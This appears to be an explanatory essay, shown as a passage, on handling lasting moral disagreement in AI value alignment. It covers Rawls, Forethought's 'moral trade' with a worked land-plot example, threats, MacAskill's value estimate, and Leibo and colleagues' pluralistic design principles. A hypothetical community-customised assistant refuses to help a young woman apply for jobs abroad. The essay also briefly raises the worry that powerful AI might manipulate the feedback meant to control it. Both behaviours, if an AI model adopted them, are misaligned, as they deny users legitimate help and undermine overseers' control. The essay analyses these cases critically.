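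Rawls says that agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to assess evidence and decide what the principles require. He would have them rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. That would help courts decide whether Ruth's mother is frail or whether a nursing home is safe, but not whether a mother can release her daughter from a duty.

Shared norms are more stable when every side's reasons support them in nearly all the cases they cover. A ban on torturing prisoners meets this condition, since it is hard to think of a realistic case in which the lawyer's reason applies and the villager's doesn't. The rule about parents covers much more varied cases, so it will need to be amended more often. People who want to rely on such agreement therefore have reason to keep the list of shared norms short and to decide in advance how they will amend it.

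### Gains from trade between moral views

People can also cooperate by making use of their differences. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better for it, though neither has changed the other's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about such exchanges in his 2015 article "Moral Trade".

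For an example with numbers, suppose that Ruth's people and Daniel's people are about to settle some empty land, with ten plots near their old towns and ten far away. Ruth's people want to build houses for three generations, close to the family graves. Daniel's people want somewhere for young people to start again. Each group divides 100 points among the twenty plots according to how much it values them, and each begins with five plots of each kind:

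| | Ruth's people | Daniel's people |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one near plot | 8 | 3 |
| Value of one far plot | 2 | 7 |
| Total before trading (five near, five far) | 50 | 50 |
| Total after trading (Ruth's people take all the near plots, Daniel's all the far ones) | 80 | 70 |

The points show how much each group gets of what it wants, without anyone having to compare how intensely the two groups care. CEV requires that comparison because it gives more weight to stronger preferences.

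They might do better still by sharing every plot. An architect could design a house where three generations live under one roof but each adult has a separate flat and front door. If this design gave each group nine tenths of what it wanted from a plot, and they shared all twenty plots, both would reach 90. Forethought calls something that serves two views at once a hybrid good. Its example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

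Forethought expects some reasons for trade to outlast even very advanced technology. Groups may want different natural resources or resources in different places, and they may differ in their patience and tolerance for risk. For example, people with fairly ordinary moral views could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a minority who want the greatest possible total wellbeing could take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI might also make such deals easier by finding trades people had missed and making contracts unbreakable.

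### When trade fails

The land deal worked because the groups wanted different plots. If both had valued every plot at 5 points, swapping plots would have gained them nothing. A hybrid might not help either. If the shared house achieved only 40% of what each group wanted, each group would get 40 points from using all the land together, compared with 50 from dividing it.

Forethought thinks this is likely when the supporters of each view want as much as possible of one very specific thing, and value the billionth unit as much as the first. Views whose supporters are content with less take far fewer resources to satisfy, so Forethought recommends making sure those supporters get the small share they need.

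Having similar values can make trade harder. Suppose Annie and Bob both come to care most about worship, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship will honour both gods. Partial convergence could therefore leave two groups worse off. For example, if Daniel's people came to value the near plots as much as Ruth's people do, but for a different purpose, the two groups would have less to trade even though their values had become more similar.

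The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement that may or may not allow a compromise. Some people think that a great future must be recognisably human in its values. Others think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, so they can share that norm for now. If the first group cared only about what happens on Earth and nearby, the two groups could later divide up the galaxies. But if the first group thinks an inhuman civilisation would be a loss anywhere, there may be no division that both would accept.

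Trade also leaves people's starting positions largely intact. Suppose Ruth's people begin with only one near plot and one far plot, worth 10 points to them, and Daniel's people hold the other eighteen, worth 90 points to them. Ruth's people swap their far plot for a near one, which raises their total to 16 points and that of Daniel's people to 94. Both sides chose the trade and gained from it, but Ruth's people still have very little of what they want. If an AI helped people trade without first asking whether their shares were fair, it would preserve whatever distribution of power it found.

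The result also depends on what would happen if the talks broke down, and on when they take place. Forethought observes that nobody yet knows what they would value after reflection. People might therefore be more willing to commit to a widely endorsed process now than after they learn which side of the dispute they are on. Early agreement could also require smaller concessions, because people who are still fairly poor mostly want things they can get enough of.

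A majority can also prevent trades by banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised. A hedonist could argue that these governments have banned the best goods money can buy. Similarly, voters in Daniel's country could outlaw three-generation houses as fire hazards without thinking much about what Ruth's people would lose.

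Threats are the most serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably wish she had never been there to bargain with, whereas both people in an ordinary trade are glad they could bargain.

Small threats can do a lot of damage on some moral views. Imagine that people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things. If a unit spent on harm does as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the future is worth

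0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

of its best possible value. If harm weighs 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing, as in Cederborg's example of the 1 per cent who want a hell. Threats can also work without anyone carrying them out. People with decent values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who have no such scruples.

A law against extortion could help, but it may be hard to define what the law should forbid. Forethought points out that existing laws on blackmail and duress don't exclude every threat of this kind. If Daniel's people say they will close the border unless Ruth's people let their daughters leave, Daniel's people may see this as ordinary bargaining and Ruth's people may see it as a threat. To trade safely, the two groups would have to agree on what counts as a threat, who owns what at the start, and who enforces contracts.

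They may even disagree about whether some things should be for sale. Someone can believe that buying carbon offsets makes the world better and still think it is wrong to buy them. If Daniel's people offered to pay Ruth's people for every daughter who went abroad, Ruth's aunts might think naming a price was more shameful than a daughter's leaving.

### What the 5–10 per cent estimate measures

Forethought concludes that trade among people who partly agree is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of the value available, though this doesn't mean it considers such a future likely. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had earlier written that the expected value of the future, given survival, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, but he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after analysing them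 in more depth.

The expected value of the future is the average value of everything that might happen if humanity survives, weighted by probability. It would be 5 per cent of the best possible future's value if we had a 5 per cent chance of that future and a 95 per cent chance of a worthless one, or if we were certain to get a future one twentieth as good as the best. MacAskill's estimate is his own judgement of this average, not the probability that people's values will converge or that moral trade will succeed. It depends on the essay's assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. Someone who thought that many futures would be nearly as good as possible could accept everything Forethought says about trade and still give a much higher figure.

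### Designing for disagreement that lasts

Rawls and Forethought hope that people with different values will find terms they can all accept. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, assume that some people will always dislike the terms. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values.

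Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They suspect that people working on AI safety can drop the axiom in the same way. The comparison shows that a theory without convergence can be coherent, but theorists can't choose whether Ruth and Daniel would agree after reflection. Leibo and colleagues partly concede this when they say that researchers should study convergence empirically instead of assuming it. Their proposal is more persuasive as practical advice that designers should plan for disagreement because they can't count on it going away.

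They also give a reason to be wary of the subtraction account. Breaking an important rule often brings the same punishment as breaking a pointless one, so people inside a culture can't easily tell which rules sustain cooperation. Research on traditional societies also finds that people rely on inherited techniques without knowing why they work. Removing every custom that nobody can justify may therefore remove one that people needed. But the same ignorance should make us doubt anyone who insists that a particular custom is essential.

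Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question "How can we live together?" They describe societies as patchwork quilts, and think an AI should behave appropriately in whichever patch it finds itself. They propose four design principles:

1. **Contextual grounding.** An AI should know about the situation it is in, including the place, people's social roles and local customs. This requires personal data, so developers also need strong privacy protections.
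2. **Community customization.** Different communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. **Continual adaptation.** An AI should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as their norms change.
4. **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each control some of the decisions, so that no single authority controls them all.

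One company could supply the same underlying model to both countries, with basic safety limits nobody could remove. When Ruth asked her assistant about the job, it might begin with what her family had arranged for her parents, while Daniel's might begin with what he hoped to do with his life. Leibo and colleagues think a single assistant for everyone would have to be bland enough for the least forgiving audience, and so would be little use to either of them.

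### Is this a fair account of CEV?

Leibo and colleagues present CEV as an example of what the blogger Scott Alexander calls mistake theory, which treats disagreements as errors that better reasoning would correct. They acknowledge that careful versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, but they also say CEV treats today's disagreements as noise to filter out. That criticism is only partly fair, because CEV can act on partial convergence.

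Another of their objections is stronger and would apply even if everyone's values converged. CEV puts the wishes people would have after idealisation ahead of the wishes they have now. Ruth could reasonably ask why a hypothetical version of herself should overrule her, even if it agreed with Daniel's. Leibo and colleagues add that anyone who tries to identify the one true set of values is likely to dismiss people whose ways of reasoning don't fit, and that this can become coercive.

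### Who may overrule a community?

Suppose the elders of Ruth's town customise its assistant to tell daughters that leaving is shameful and to refuse to help them apply for jobs abroad. The assistant knows the local customs very well and follows them. It also learns from approval and disapproval, which in this case teach it to refuse. When it helps a young woman with an application, her uncles complain, but she says nothing when it refuses, because complaining would get her into trouble.

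Leibo and colleagues deny that every practice is acceptable. They say that people who live together despite their differences often rely on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They see these as principles that particular societies have come to defend because they protect coexistence, rather than as timeless truths. They also mention that the American federal government enforced school desegregation against local opposition.

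People can criticise the elders without believing in rational convergence. Daniel can object because he values freedom, and Ruth because her brothers owe as much as she does. Polycentric governance might also help her, since a regulator could forbid assistants from treating daughters differently, or a platform could let each user choose her own settings. But the framework lacks a way to decide whether the regulator or the elders should win. Its main standard is whether society can manage conflict without violence, and an unjust custom may be very peaceful if the people it harms have learned to keep quiet. The case for desegregation was that segregation was wrong, even though ending it caused a good deal of conflict in the short run.

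Fixed requirements for AI, as proposed in the 2026 position paper, are one way to fill this gap. A requirement of honesty would stop the assistant from lying to Ruth about life abroad. A requirement to obey the law would help her only if the law favored her. Whoever wrote the requirements would also need to justify them to communities that had no part in writing them, which brings back the problem of finding norms that everyone can support.

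### Support for the procedures themselves

Leibo and colleagues say that institutions can work without universal support. People may obey a judge because they think the process is legitimate, because they fear the police, because they benefit from the system, or out of habit. Most legal systems work this way. But by Rawls's test, people who obey only out of fear or for their own benefit have a modus vivendi, and may stop obeying when the balance of power shifts.

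The framework is supposed to prevent such a shift by spreading power among many authorities. For power to stay spread out, enough people have to resist anyone who tries to concentrate it, including their own leaders, and they need some shared commitment to do that. A thin one could be enough, such as a common fear of being dominated, but an AI that made one group nearly invulnerable would remove that group's reason for the fear. Leibo and colleagues answer a related worry, that powerful AI systems could manipulate the feedback meant to control them, by saying that people should design feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This describes a goal without explaining how the mechanisms could achieve it.

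Their own criticism of AI safety campaigns also applies to polycentric governance. They point out that nearly everyone can endorse "prevent human extinction" as a slogan, but that making it concrete means choosing which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life to preserve. Polycentric governance is just as easy to endorse in the abstract, but someone still has to say which authority decides what Ruth's assistant may tell her.

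### Choosing before anyone knows

If people build an AI that acts on extrapolated values, they will have to choose among these responses without knowing how far those values converge. If they wrongly assume full convergence, a powerful AI could impose one culture's ranking on everyone, perhaps irreversibly. If they plan for disagreement and people later come to agree, the builders can change the plan, provided they haven't made it permanent.

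Caution also harms people. If people in 1750 had treated slavery as a local norm on which communities would always differ, enslaved people would have suffered from the delay in ending it. This is a reason to enforce from the start the few prohibitions that people support for many different reasons, and to leave questions such as who looks after elderly parents to trade and local choice.

| How far values converge | Response that fits best | Cost of assuming more agreement than there is | Cost of assuming less agreement than there is |
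|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | Act on the shared values, once people can understand and accept them | None, since there is no more agreement to assume | Communities keep harmful customs that everyone would have given up |
| Partly | Enforce the norms that all sides support, and let people trade over the rest | One side's ranking becomes everyone's, perhaps for good | People give up protections that all sides would have supported |
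| Not at all | Trade where the groups want different things, and rely on institutions that spread power where they don't | Shared rules break down in new cases, or the strongest group imposes its values | None, since there is no less agreement to assume |
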